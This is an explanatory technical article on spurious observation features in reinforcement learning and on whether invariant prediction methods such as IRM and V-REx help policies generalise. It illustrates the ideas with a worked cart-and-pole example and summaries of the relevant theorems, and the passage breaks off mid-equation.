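# Spurious observation features in partially observable reinforcement learning, and whether invariant prediction helps a policy generalise

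## Spurious features, partial observability and invariant prediction

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A spurious feature is a part of the agent's observation that helps predict reward or good actions in training, but whose relationship to them changes between versions of the task. An agent that relies on one can do well in training and then fail when someone moves or recalibrates a sensor, even though the task hasn't changed. Invariant prediction methods aim to prevent this by using training data from several versions of the task and keeping only the predictive relationships that hold in all of them.

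The idea came from supervised learning, where a program learns to predict a known target such as the label of an image. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the classifier can succeed by using the background, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. The paper calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another, the difference is evidence that the correlation between cows and pasture is unstable, and shuffling the two collections together discards that evidence.

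*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to simulated control tasks. Both tested it in nearly the same way, by adding a rescaled copy of a state variable to the agent's observations.

### States, observations and return

The cart and pole is a standard reinforcement learning task. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to it, and a motor pushes the cart left or right to swing the pole upright and keep it there. The state s is everything about the system that affects what happens next: the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocities of both. At each time step the agent receives an observation o, takes an action a (a push of some strength) and collects a reward r, a number that is high while the pole is upright. The agent's policy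 is the rule that turns observations into actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, often with later rewards discounted, and training searches for a policy with high expected return.

Predicting reward and predicting return require different information. Zhang and colleagues note that in the CartPole benchmark, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires the velocities of the cart and pole. The velocities matter because a pole that is upright but falling fast gives full reward now and little a moment later.

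A task is partially observable when the current observation does not fully determine the state. The cart and pole become partially observable if the velocity sensors are missing or the sensors are noisy. With noisy sensors, a reading of two degrees may come from a pole at one degree or at three. States with different expected returns can produce the same observation, so no function of that observation alone predicts the return exactly. Memory helps to some extent. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a four-legged robot whose motors responded with a delay, and they gave the policy the current and the past five observations and actions.

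In most writing on reinforcement learning, "environment" means the world in which the agent acts, but in work on invariance it means one version of a task, with its own way of producing observations. Some papers call this a domain, including *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020), which describes each domain by three mappings: from state and action to the next state, from state to observation, and from state and action to reward. In the experiments with scaled copies, only the second mapping differs between environments, while the cart, the pole and the reward stay the same.

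### A noise-free copy with a changing scale

In those experiments the agent observes

o = (s + ε, ηs′).

The first part, s + ε, is the state with noise ε added. In the second part, s′ is a noise-free copy of one or two state variables, and η is a scale factor that is constant within each environment but differs between environments. Krueger and colleagues set η to 1 and 2 in the two training environments and to 3 in the test environment. Zhang and colleagues used the same three factors on the cart and pole. They copied one state variable, used Gaussian noise N(0, 0.01), and also gave the agent a label for its environment.

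The noise is there to make the copy attractive. A small calculation, much simpler than the experiments, shows how strong the attraction is. Suppose that the agent must estimate the pole's angle θ, that θ varies around zero with variance 1, and that the sensor noise has variance 0.1. A linear estimate puts a weight a on the noisy angle and a weight b on the copy, and its mean squared error in an environment with scale factor η is

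(a + bη − 1)² + 0.1a².

In a single environment, the best choice is to ignore the noisy sensor and set b = 1/η, which gives zero error. No single value of b does this at both η = 1 and η = 2. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, the average error is lowest at a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, where it is 0.05 (0.065 at η = 1 and 0.035 at η = 2). An estimate from the noisy angle alone does best with a weight of about 0.91, which gives an error of 0.091 in every environment. Using the copy therefore cuts the average training error almost by half.

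At η = 3, using the copy makes the estimate worse. The estimate now multiplies the true angle by 0.5 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.4 on average, so a pole leaning 10 degrees appears to lean 14, and a policy that acts on the estimate pushes the cart too hard. The error rises to 0.185, about double that of the noisy angle alone. A neural network's error at η = 3 could be smaller or much larger, because the copied values extend beyond the training range and the network need not extrapolate linearly.

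The copy is still informative, however. An agent that knew η could divide the copy by it and recover s′ exactly, at any scale, but a fixed rule for reading the copy fails.

### Distractors, and ways in which environments differ

A distractor is an added part of the observation that the task does not require. Some distractors carry no information about reward. If the cart's observations included a thermometer reading from another building, a learner might give it a small weight by accident, but more data from the same environments would drive that weight towards zero. The scaled copy is also a distractor, because the observation still includes the noisy state, but it carries information about reward. More data from η = 1 and η = 2 therefore leaves the weight at 0.3. This makes spurious features harder to deal with than uninformative distractors, and is why they require several environments.

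Zhang and colleagues fitted linear predictors to a system of three variables in which the third influences neither of the others, and then forced that third variable to new values. A predictor restricted to the first two variables had no generalisation error, while any nonzero weight on the third could make the error arbitrarily large. They describe the third variable as uncorrelated, but by their equations it follows the second variable one step later, with noise. The example still shows that an accidental weight can be harmless in training but cause large errors after an intervention. The coloured-key task of Sonar and colleagues lies somewhere between the two cases. A robot in a grid of rooms must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The keys are red or green in training and may be grey at test. Colour does not cause reward, but it is one way of recognising a key, and an ordinarily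 trained policy performs much worse when the colour is new.

Environments can differ in two basic ways. X is a predictor's input, here the observation, and Y is its target, such as the coming reward. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), how often inputs occur, while P(Y|X), the relationship between input and target, stays fixed. If the pole starts each attempt at a wider range of angles and the sensors are unchanged, a given reading still means the same thing, but the agent meets unfamiliar readings more often. Krueger and colleagues call a change in P(Y|X) concept shift. Changing η causes concept shift for the copy, because a copied value of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 0.2 at η = 1 but 0.1 at η = 2. Raising η also spreads the copied values over a wider range, so covariate shift occurs too. In reinforcement learning, covariate shift occurs even when nobody changes the environment, because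 a policy visits different states as it improves.

Unequal noise, or heteroskedasticity, has two senses that are easy to confuse because both papers on supervised invariance use the word. In the usual statistical sense, the target is harder to predict at some inputs than at others. For example, the reward might be nearly certain when the pole hangs straight down and uncertain when it is close to tipping over. In the sense used by Arjovsky and colleagues, the same input leaves more uncertainty about the target in one environment than in another, as when one laboratory's cart runs on a rougher track. From here on, we call the first unequal noise between inputs and the second unequal noise between environments.

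### Three training objectives

Let the risk R_e be a predictor's average loss on data from environment e. All of these methods aim for a low worst-case risk over a set of environments larger than the training set. Sonar and colleagues work with return, so they aim for a high worst-case return. Nobody can compute the worst case over the larger set during training, so each method minimises a substitute that needs only the m training environments.

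Pooled training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is the default. With n_e examples from environment e and n examples in total, it minimises

(1/n) Σ_e n_e R_e.

Empirical risk minimisation pools all examples and uses any feature that lowers the average loss. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example where it fails for a different reason than with the scaled copy. A variable X₁ causes the target Y, with noise of variance σ², and Y causes X₂, with noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs gives X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 10/11 in an environment where σ² is 10 and 20/21 where it is 20. Pooling the two environments therefore puts nearly all the weight on X₂, an effect of the target, and the prediction fails if someone sets X₂ by hand. Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient, 1, in both environments.

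Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns that last observation into a requirement. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a final predictor w on top of it, and solves

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄, in every training environment e.

A representation meets the invariance requirement if the same final predictor is the best one in each environment separately. For squared error and similar losses, this means that the average target, given the extracted features, is the same in every environment. Even a representation that discards all the inputs can satisfy this requirement, so the sum of risks stays in the objective.

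As written, the problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ is the whole predictor and w is a dummy number that multiplies its output. If the gradient at w = 1 is not zero in some environment, scaling the output up or down would reduce the loss there, so the predictor is not optimal for that environment. In the cart and pole example, the best multiplier for the pooled estimate, with weights 0.5 and 0.3, is about 1.20 at η = 1 and about 0.89 at η = 2, so both environments incur a penalty. For the estimate from the noisy angle alone, the best multiplier is 1 in both environments, so the penalty is zero. The weight λ sets the balance between low loss and invariance. In this example,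 a strong penalty leads to the estimate from the noisy angle alone, because every other linear estimate with zero penalty has a much higher loss. With a neural network, the penalty makes the problem non-convex, so the solution that training reaches can depend on the starting parameters.

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), the method of Krueger and colleagues, does without the split into representation and predictor and compares the risks themselves:

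minimise Σ_e R_e + β Var(R_1, …, R_m).

A predictor that relies on an unstable feature should do better in some environments than in others, and this should show up as variance in its risk across environments. With β = 0, the objective reduces to pooled training with every environment weighted equally. A large β forces the risks to be nearly equal, even if that means raising the risk in the environment where the predictor did best. The name comes from the assumption that differences at test time may run in the same directions as those seen in training but go further, as when a scale factor is 1 or 2 in training and 3 at test time.

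Equal risks across the training environments do not guarantee that an estimate ignores the spurious feature. In the calculation with the pole, the estimate from the noisy angle alone has a risk of 0.091 in both environments. An estimate with weights of about 0.53 and 0.32 also has equal risks, because it undershoots at η = 1 by as much as it overshoots at η = 2. Its risk is only 0.053, so its V-REx objective is lower at every β, but at η = 3 its error is 0.25, worse than that of pooled training. A third training environment with another η would rule out such estimates, since the error is a quadratic function of η and can take the same value at two scale factors but not at three, unless b is zero. The theorems on when invariance identifies the right features are largely about conditions of this kind. The calculation does not settle what happens in the actual experiments, where neural networks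 predict rewards instead of estimating an angle linearly, but it shows that two environments may be too few even in a case this simple.

The two penalties also respond differently to noise. If the target is intrinsically harder to predict in one environment than in another, even the ideal predictor has unequal risks, so V-REx penalises it but IRM does not. V-REx has the advantage under covariate shift. When the input-target relationship is already the same in every environment, the IRM penalty has nothing to correct, while V-REx can still give more weight to the environments with the highest loss.

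### From prediction to return

All three objectives concern predictors, but an agent also has to act. Both 2020 papers trained their agents with Soft Actor-Critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). Its critic is a neural network that estimates the expected return after a given action, and its actor is the policy. Training adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimated returns, with a bonus for randomness that keeps the agent exploring. A replay buffer stores past steps (what the agent observed, what it did, the reward and what it observed next), and both networks learn from random batches of them.

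An invariance penalty can therefore be applied in several places. Zhang and colleagues applied IRM, one of their baselines, to the critic's loss. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an additional predictor that helped shape its representation by learning to forecast the next three rewards from the observation and the next three actions. In both cases, the benefit for behaviour is indirect. A penalty can make a forecast more stable without improving the actions, and it can also increase training error, which nearly doubles in the pole example when the copy is given up.

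Success is often measured by the generalisation gap, which is performance in the training environments minus performance in unseen ones. A method can shrink this gap by doing better in unseen environments, but also by doing worse in training, and a policy that never lifts the pole in any environment has a gap of zero. Return in the unseen environments is a safer measure. The comparison should be pooled training on the same data, because it already uses every training environment and requires nothing extra. The question is then whether penalising non-invariant relationships raises return in unseen environments compared with pooled training.

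## What theory says about when invariance finds the right features

A relationship that holds in every training environment can still fail in a new one. Several theorems give conditions under which it will hold there too, and they differ mainly in how many environments they require and what the learner must be able to observe. The conditions are about causes and effects because the theorems draw on causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out which variables influence which.

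### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) describes data with a structural equation model, in which an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. An intervention changes one or more of these equations. For example, a do-intervention holds a variable at a fixed value. As long as no intervention changes the equation for the target Y, a prediction of Y from all its direct causes works equally well in every environment. A prediction from the effects of Y, or from only some of its causes, may work better in some environments than in others.

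In the linear case, the assumption is that in every environment e

Y^e = μ + X^e γ* + ε^e,

where μ is a constant, the coefficients γ* are the same everywhere, and the noise ε^e has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the inputs with nonzero coefficients. Call the set of those inputs S*. The direct causes of Y form such a set.

Invariant causal prediction uses this property to infer the causes of Y. It regresses Y on each subset of the inputs and tests whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals (the prediction errors) are the same in all environments. It returns the inputs shared by all the subsets that pass. In one of the paper's examples, from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of a gene varied more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, so the empty subset failed the test. When the regression included the activity of a second gene, the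 difference was no longer significant, and the subset containing that gene passed.

If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every input the method returns belongs to S*. This is because S* is one of the subsets tested, and when it passes, the intersection of the passing subsets cannot contain anything outside it.

This guarantee rules out false discoveries but not missed ones. With only one environment nothing can vary, so the empty subset passes and the method returns nothing. Adding environments, or making them differ more, makes more subsets fail and so reveals more of the causes. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can identify all the direct causes if there is a separate intervention on each variable other than the target. Each intervention must either set its variable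 to a value other than its usual mean or change the size of its noise. Two environments are enough if the second changes the noise of every variable at once, by independent random factors. Some interventions don't help, such as one on a variable unrelated to all the others.

The condition about the mean matters because effects can cancel. Suppose that Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise and that X₃ is −X₂ plus independent noise, with the noise in X₂ and X₃ equally large. Holding either X₂ or X₃ at zero leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. The empty subset therefore passes the invariance test, so the method finds neither cause, even with unlimited data.

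The search also takes a lot of computation, since 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the number of causes in advance or screening the inputs first. IRM and V-REx replace the search with a penalty that a neural network can be trained to minimise by gradient descent. They also drop the statistical tests on which the guarantee depends, so any guarantee for them has to be proved separately.

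### When equal losses are enough

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* contains two such theorems. Both concern a strict version of the method, which considers only predictors whose risks are exactly equal in all the environments of a given set and picks the one with the lowest risk. They share three assumptions:

- The inputs include every direct cause of the target.
- The environments correspond to interventions on the inputs, which leave the equation for the target alone.
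- The target is equally hard to predict at every input, so there is no unequal noise between inputs.

Theorem 1 covers linear models with mean squared error. If the environments include three distinct do-interventions on each input (thirty for ten inputs), the strict method recovers the true coefficients of the equation for Y, which are zero for every input that is not a direct cause of Y.

The number three comes from a quadratic equation. Let α_i be the difference between the true coefficient of input X_i and the predictor's coefficient, and suppose that some of these differences are not zero. Among the inputs with a nonzero difference, choose one, X_j, that influences none of the others. The residual is then α_j X_j + U, where U collects the other inputs' contributions and the noise in Y. Holding X_j at a value x does not change the distribution of U, so the risk under that intervention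 is

α_j² x² + 2α_j E[U] x + E[U²].

This must equal the fixed risk in the environment without an intervention. A quadratic equation in x has at most two solutions, so with three distinct values of x, at least one intervention produces a different risk. The risks can all be equal only if α_j = 0, which contradicts the choice of X_j.

A case with one input shows how two interventions can leave an error undetected. Let X have mean 0 and variance 1, let the predictor's coefficient be wrong by α, and let the noise in Y have variance σ². The risk is α² + σ² without an intervention and α²x² + σ² when X is held at x. At x = 1 and x = −1 these are equal, so the risks are the same in ordinary data and under both interventions despite the wrong coefficient. Requiring the lowest risk would still pick the right coefficient here, but it does not always do so, as the pole example below shows. The method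 of Peters and colleagues needs only one of the two interventions to detect the error, because it compares whole distributions of residuals. Holding X at 1 shifts the average residual from 0 to α and reduces the variance from α² + σ² to σ². Mean squared error is the squared average plus the variance, so the two changes cancel.

Theorem 2 drops the assumption of linearity. It covers any predictor that outputs a probability distribution for Y and any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted distribution is the true one. If the risks must be equal under every possible intervention on the inputs, the strict method accepts only the true mechanism, which is the distribution of Y given its direct causes. The true mechanism has equal risk everywhere because Y is equally hard to predict at every input. Any other predictor differs from it at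 some input x, and so has a higher risk in the environment where an intervention fixes the inputs at x. Because each predictor's risk is the same in every environment, the other predictor's risk is higher in all of them.

The set of environments in Theorem 2 is infinite, and Krueger and colleagues present the theorem only as insight into how equal risks relate to causes. They add that pooled training does not have this property even with all those environments, because its solution depends on how much data comes from each. If nearly all the data come from environments where a spurious feature works, pooled training uses that feature.

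### Which variables a policy needs

These theorems are about predicting a single target, such as the next reward, but an agent needs to predict the return. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask which variables a representation must keep to be sufficient for the return.

They work with block MDPs. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a task in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. In a block MDP the agent receives an observation instead of the state, but no two states can produce the same observation. The environments share the states, the dynamics and the reward, and differ in how they turn states into observations. The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

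- Each observation determines the state that produced it.
- Given the current observation, the components of the next one are independent of each other.
- Each environment corresponds to an intervention on a single observed variable.

Under these assumptions, the variables to keep are the causal ancestors of the reward, meaning everything that influences the reward directly or through other variables at later time steps. The paper calls a representation made of exactly these variables a model-irrelevance state abstraction. Two observations that agree on these variables have the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the variables' next values. For a dishwashing robot, the kept variables would include the position of the plates and how dirty they are, but not the wallpaper.

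In the cart and pole task, the velocities affect the reward only through the next position and angle, so they are ancestors of the reward but not direct causes. An algorithm in the same paper finds the ancestors by working backwards from the reward. It applies invariant causal prediction to the reward, then to the next value of each variable it finds, and stops when it finds no new variables. It uses data from a replay buffer in which each step is labelled with its environment.

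Whether the algorithm finds all the ancestors depends on the training environments. Zhang and colleagues adopt the conditions of Peters and colleagues, which require interventions on every variable other than the current target, including the reward's ancestors. However, a technical note in their appendix allows interventions only on variables that are not ancestors of the reward, because changing an ancestor would change the dynamics that the environments are supposed to share. These two requirements are hard to satisfy together. If the ancestors and the policy behave identically in all environments, the reward has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty subset passes the invariance test and the search ends at its first step. In their linear experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the noise of all three variables, including two that the algorithm was supposed to keep. The conditions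 of Peters and colleagues are sufficient but not necessary, so identification may still be possible in a block MDP, but the borrowed guarantee fits the setting poorly.

Too little variation between training environments can leave unwanted variables in a representation that only has to be valid in training. A variable that stays constant in every training environment does no visible harm there, but if it starts to vary at test time, the representation may no longer be valid.

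A further theorem connects errors in the learned model to errors in the estimated return. Let J_R be the largest error in predicted reward over all observations and actions, let J_D be the largest error in the predicted next representation, and let γ be the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. For a policy whose estimated return changes by at most L per unit of distance in the representation, the error in the estimated return is at most

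(J_R + γ L J_D) / (1 − γ).

At a discount factor of 0.99, which Zhang and colleagues used in their cart and pole experiment, dividing by the denominator multiplies errors by 100. An error of 0.01 in each predicted reward can become an error of 1 in the return. The formula also uses the largest errors over all observations, including those from unseen environments. More data at η = 1 and η = 2 can reduce the errors there, but it does not limit the error at η = 3 unless the representation is already invariant.

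### What partial observability takes away

Partial observability violates two of the assumptions above. The theorems on equal risks require the inputs to include every direct cause of the target. The reward depends on the pole's true angle, but an agent with noisy sensors sees only a reading, which is an effect of the angle. If the velocity sensors are missing and the target is the return, some causes don't appear in the inputs at all.

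The block MDP theorem does not apply here because an observation no longer determines its state. Gaussian noise can in principle turn any angle into any reading. When the scale factor changes, different angles can also produce the same copied value. In the cart and pole experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the environment label would let an agent undo the scaling. But an invariant representation is supposed to discard both the label and the copy, leaving only the noisy reading, which does not determine the state.

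The paper gives a lower bound on the resulting error. Suppose that a policy's expected return v(s) takes finitely many values over the states, and let δ be the smallest gap between two different values. Any estimate of the return from a representation of the observation then has an average error of at least

δ · (H − 1) / log(number of different values),

where H is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the value remains once the observation is known. The argument is that an estimate must sometimes attribute an observation to the wrong state, and that each such mistake costs at least δ. The bound is positive only when H is greater than 1 (one bit, with logarithms to base 2), so it is uninformative about mild ambiguity. It holds for every representation of a single observation, whether or not the representation is invariant. Invariance can therefore remove the extra error from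 a changed scale factor, but it can't supply information that the sensors have lost.

Peters and colleagues partly address the problem of missing causes by extending their method to hidden variables that influence both the inputs and the target. They no longer require the residuals to be independent of the inputs, only to have the same distribution in every environment. The guarantee against false discoveries still holds as long as the change of environment does not affect the hidden variables. An agent could easily violate that condition, because a policy that misreads the copy at one scale factor pushes the cart differently there, which changes how often the pole reaches each velocity.

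### The pole example again

The earlier calculation with the pole's angle, an illustration that does not come from any of the papers, shows what can happen outside these assumptions. The table gives the mean squared errors of three predictors, each with weight a on the noisy angle and weight b on the copy. Training uses η = 1 and η = 2.

| Predictor | a | b | Error at η = 1 | Error at η = 2 | Error at η = 3 |
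|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.065 | 0.035 | 0.185 |
| Lowest error with exactly equal training errors | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.252 |
| Invariant (noisy angle only) | 0.909 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

The noisy reading and the copy are both effects of the angle. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the inputs common to every subset that passes its test. The empty subset passes because the angle has the same distribution in both environments, so the method would return no inputs. That is correct, since neither input is a cause, but it doesn't help predict the angle. The subset with only the noisy reading does help, and it also passes if the angle and the noise are Gaussian. As Krueger and colleagues point out, invariant prediction can sometimes use relationships that are not causal.

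As the earlier calculation showed, strict equalisation of the risks prefers the predictor in the second row to the invariant one, and a third training scale would rule out the second-row predictor. The argument has the same form as the proof of Theorem 1, except that the quadratic is in η and the environments rescale an input instead of fixing it at a constant. The experiments with scaled copies used two training scales, but the argument requires three.

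Exact IRM needs only two scales to select the invariant predictor, with b = 0. Write u = a + bη for the total weight on the true angle. Multiplying the estimate by a constant cannot improve it in a given environment if and only if u² + 0.1a² = u, where 0.1 is the variance of the sensor noise. This equation is quadratic, so u could equal one solution at η = 1 and the other at η = 2. Two predictors with b ≠ 0 do this, but exact IRM does not select them because each has an average training error of 0.5, which is higher than the invariant predictor's. Exact IRM also rules out using both inputs as separate features, because the best weight on the copy is 1/η, which differs between the environments.

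In practice, both methods use penalties of finite strength, so b is never exactly zero, because near the invariant predictor a small positive b lowers the average error in proportion to b but raises either penalty only in proportion to b². The β required in V-REx also depends on how the training scales are spaced. With a third scale at η = 1.5, the invariant predictor has a lower V-REx objective than the predictor in the second row of the table only when β exceeds about 1,000. With the third scale at η = 3, it has the lower objective at every β, including zero.

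The linear example does not predict how the methods will rank with neural networks, because neural networks can represent many more relationships and are trained on data that changes with the policy.

### Too few environments for too many features

IRM did well in the pole example partly because there was only one spurious input. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study what happens when there are many. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and two groups of hidden features depend on it. The invariant features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while the mean and variance of the environmental features change between environments. The learner sees a mixture from which both groups can in principle be recovered, and it has unlimited data from each of E environments.

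When observations are a linear mixture of the underlying features and the learned representation is also linear, the IRM solution uses only the invariant features if the number of training environments, E, is larger than the number of environmental features, d. This solution has the lowest possible worst-case risk. If E is d or smaller, the solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only environmental features can have a lower training risk than the best invariant one.

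The threshold comes from counting equations. A learner can combine the d environmental features into one by giving each a weight. The combined feature looks invariant if its best coefficient for predicting the label is the same in every training environment. This gives one equation per environment and d weights to adjust, so a solution generally exists when E is no larger than d. A new environment adds an equation that the weights were not chosen to satisfy, and the predictor fails there. The pole example, with two environments and one spurious input, is on the favourable side of the threshold, though the theorem is about classification and does not cover it directly. An image can contain thousands of environmental features, but few reinforcement learning experiments train in that many environments.

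With nonlinear predictors, adding training environments does not solve the problem unless they roughly cover the range of possible test environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is almost optimal for the penalised IRM objective and almost identical to the best invariant predictor on the training data. In an environment whose environmental features have sufficiently different means, it makes the same predictions as a model trained on the pooled data for nearly every input. If the correlations between those features and the label are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. Such a predictor can exist because data with many features concentrate in narrow regions around their means. A flexible predictor can behave invariantly in the regions that contain the training data, and the penalty does not constrain its behaviour elsewhere.

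Rosenfeld and colleagues report that all their theorems also apply to later alternatives to IRM, including the penalty on the variance of the risks. They conclude that none of these methods fundamentally improves on pooled training in their setting. For nonlinear predictors, this conclusion is stronger than their theorem supports, because the theorem shows that a bad solution exists and scores well, not that gradient descent will find it. A training procedure might favour simpler solutions that stay invariant outside the training regions. But the good result would then come from the procedure, not the penalty, so the IRM objective alone does not justify expecting success on distant environments.

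The linear results for IRM and V-REx both imply that the number of environments has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Under Theorem 1 of Krueger and colleagues, V-REx succeeds with three interventions per input. Under the IRM theorem, IRM fails when there are no more environments than environmental features.

### Features that are identifiable but hard to find

Even when the environments contain enough information, a learner may be unable to extract it in a reasonable time. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct problems in which a single direction in the input space carries all the invariant information about the target. Exhaustive search finds this direction from a number of samples polynomial in the problem size, but takes exponential time. If a related problem is as hard as they assume, no polynomial-time algorithm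 can find the direction even approximately.

The construction starts from a sparse recovery problem. The inputs Z are numerous, and the target Y depends on them only through a weighted sum of a few. The paper assumes that no efficient algorithm can work out which few. It then adds one spurious input,

W = μ_e Y + noise,

where μ_e differs between environments. Two environments are enough for the invariant direction to be identifiable, because W has a different covariance with Y in each. An efficient algorithm that found the invariant direction would also solve the original problem, contrary to the assumption.

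The result concerns the worst case and depends on an assumption. Zhou and colleagues motivate the assumption with planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, but do not claim that it follows from known results about that problem. Comparing covariances easily identifies W as spurious. The hard part is finding the useful combination of the inputs Z, which would be just as hard without W. The theorem therefore shows that a learner can identify a feature as spurious and still be unable to find a replacement. Continuing to use W would then be reasonable for an efficient learner whose only objective is low training loss.

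The paper's statistical results apply more widely, because they describe how much the environments must differ. In a linear model where only the spurious features' dependence on the target can vary between environments, no amount of data can identify invariance if that dependence stays the same. If the changes cover every spurious direction, the invariant directions are identifiable except in degenerate cases. This requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, the same threshold as in the linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The number of samples needed per environment is proportional to 1/γ², where γ is the separation between environments and not the discount factor, so halving the separation quadruples the data required.

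Simulations by Zhou and colleagues show how much separation can matter. Their standard setting had four environments and 20 input features, of which 4 were invariant, and they measured the share of the invariant features that a method found. Raising the separation from 0.1 to 0.6 increased this share from 20%, the level of random guessing, to 100%. Raising the number of samples from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. The general condition would require 17 environments for the 16 spurious features, but four were enough here. Each feature was either entirely invariant or entirely spurious, a structure that makes the problem much easier. On the hardest simulated problems, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search, although these simulations did not implement the construction from the theorem.

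The paper also suggests computing each feature's correlation with the target in every environment before training, as a simple check of how much it varies. This check would give the wrong answer in the pole example. Multiplying a variable by a positive number does not change its correlations, so the noise-free copy has a correlation of exactly 1 with the angle at every scale factor and would appear to be both the most predictive input and perfectly stable. The regression coefficient is 1/η, so it does reveal the change.

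## How differences in return interact with covariate shift and noise

In the pole example, the environments differed only in the scale factor, so an estimate that ignored the copy had the same error in each. Control tasks usually differ in other ways too. When a policy does better in one environment than in another, the difference can have four causes:

- The policy relies on a spurious feature. For example, it reads the copied angle correctly at η = 1 and doubles it at η = 2.
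- The agent meets different states. The pole might start nearly upright in one environment and hang straight down in the other, which is covariate shift.
- One environment has more irreducible noise, such as random gusts that push the cart.
- The best achievable return differs. With a weaker motor, even a perfect policy needs longer to swing the pole up and collects less reward.

These causes overlap, since gusts usually lower the best achievable return as well. Only reliance on a spurious feature justifies changing which observations the agent uses. A penalty on variance depends on the size of the differences, not their source, so any of the four causes can raise it.

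In reinforcement learning, one of these causes can also lead to another, because the policy affects which states the agent visits. Suppose a policy relies on the copy and therefore pushes the cart too hard at η = 2. The pole then swings more widely in that environment, and the replay buffer fills with fast, unstable states in which the coming reward is hard to predict. Reliance on the copy has produced covariate shift, which has made prediction noisier. The contribution of each cause also changes as the policy improves, so a penalty weight that suits an early policy may not suit a later one.

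In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues expected covariate shift to favour V-REx and unequal noise to favour IRM, and noted that both conditions occur naturally in control tasks. Their evidence for both expectations came from supervised learning.

### Covariate shift in Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built the Colored MNIST test from images of handwritten digits. A classifier must tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Each digit is red or green. A green digit has an 80% chance of being labelled 5 to 9 in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

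Pooled training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, because it used the colour. IRM reached 66.9% at test and V-REx 68.7%, close to the 73.0% of a classifier trained on grey images. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some of these figures reflect tuning on the test environment. When they used the DomainBed benchmark suite and chose settings from the training environments alone, pooled training, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52% on Colored MNIST.

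Three variants added covariate shift by also making the two training environments differ in how often certain inputs occurred. One variant changed the share of the digits 0 to 4, which also changed how common each label was. Another left out 0 and 5 and changed the share of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7. The last used two versions of each colour and changed how often each version appeared. A number p set the imbalance, and at p = 0 the two training environments shared none of these inputs.

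V-REx clearly outperformed IRM in all three variants. To check whether poor settings explained IRM's results, Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the penalty weight) at each value of p. At strong imbalance, IRM did not exceed 50% accuracy with any combination. V-REx did so with 4.4% of the combinations for class imbalance and 23.7% for digit imbalance, both at p = 0.1, and with 2.0% for colour imbalance at p = 0.2.

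Those percentages correspond to about 15, 81 and 7 combinations out of 340. V-REx could therefore solve problems that IRM could not, but a user without test labels would have had little chance of picking a working combination. At high values of p, more combinations succeeded with IRM than with V-REx. V-REx more often learned a degenerate rule at those values, such as predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests, and Krueger and colleagues did not count this as a success.

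They explain why V-REx helps under covariate shift with a model that receives two types of input and must bet on one of them. Suppose that a wrong bet has a loss of 1, and that type A makes up 70% of the inputs in one training environment and 90% in the other. A model trained on the pooled data always bets on A, so its average loss is 0.3 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second. If type A falls to 10% at test, its average loss rises to 0.9. The losses are equal in both training environments only if the model bets on each type half the time, which gives an average loss of 0.5 in every environment. Equalising the losses protects against the shift here, but it raises the average training loss from 0.2 to 0.5.

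### Noise in the target

The evidence against V-REx comes from linear simulations that Arjovsky and colleagues designed and Krueger and colleagues repeated. The simplest version has the structure of the earlier example in which pooled training relied on X₂, an effect of the target:

Y = cX₁ + N_Y
X₂ = kY + N₂

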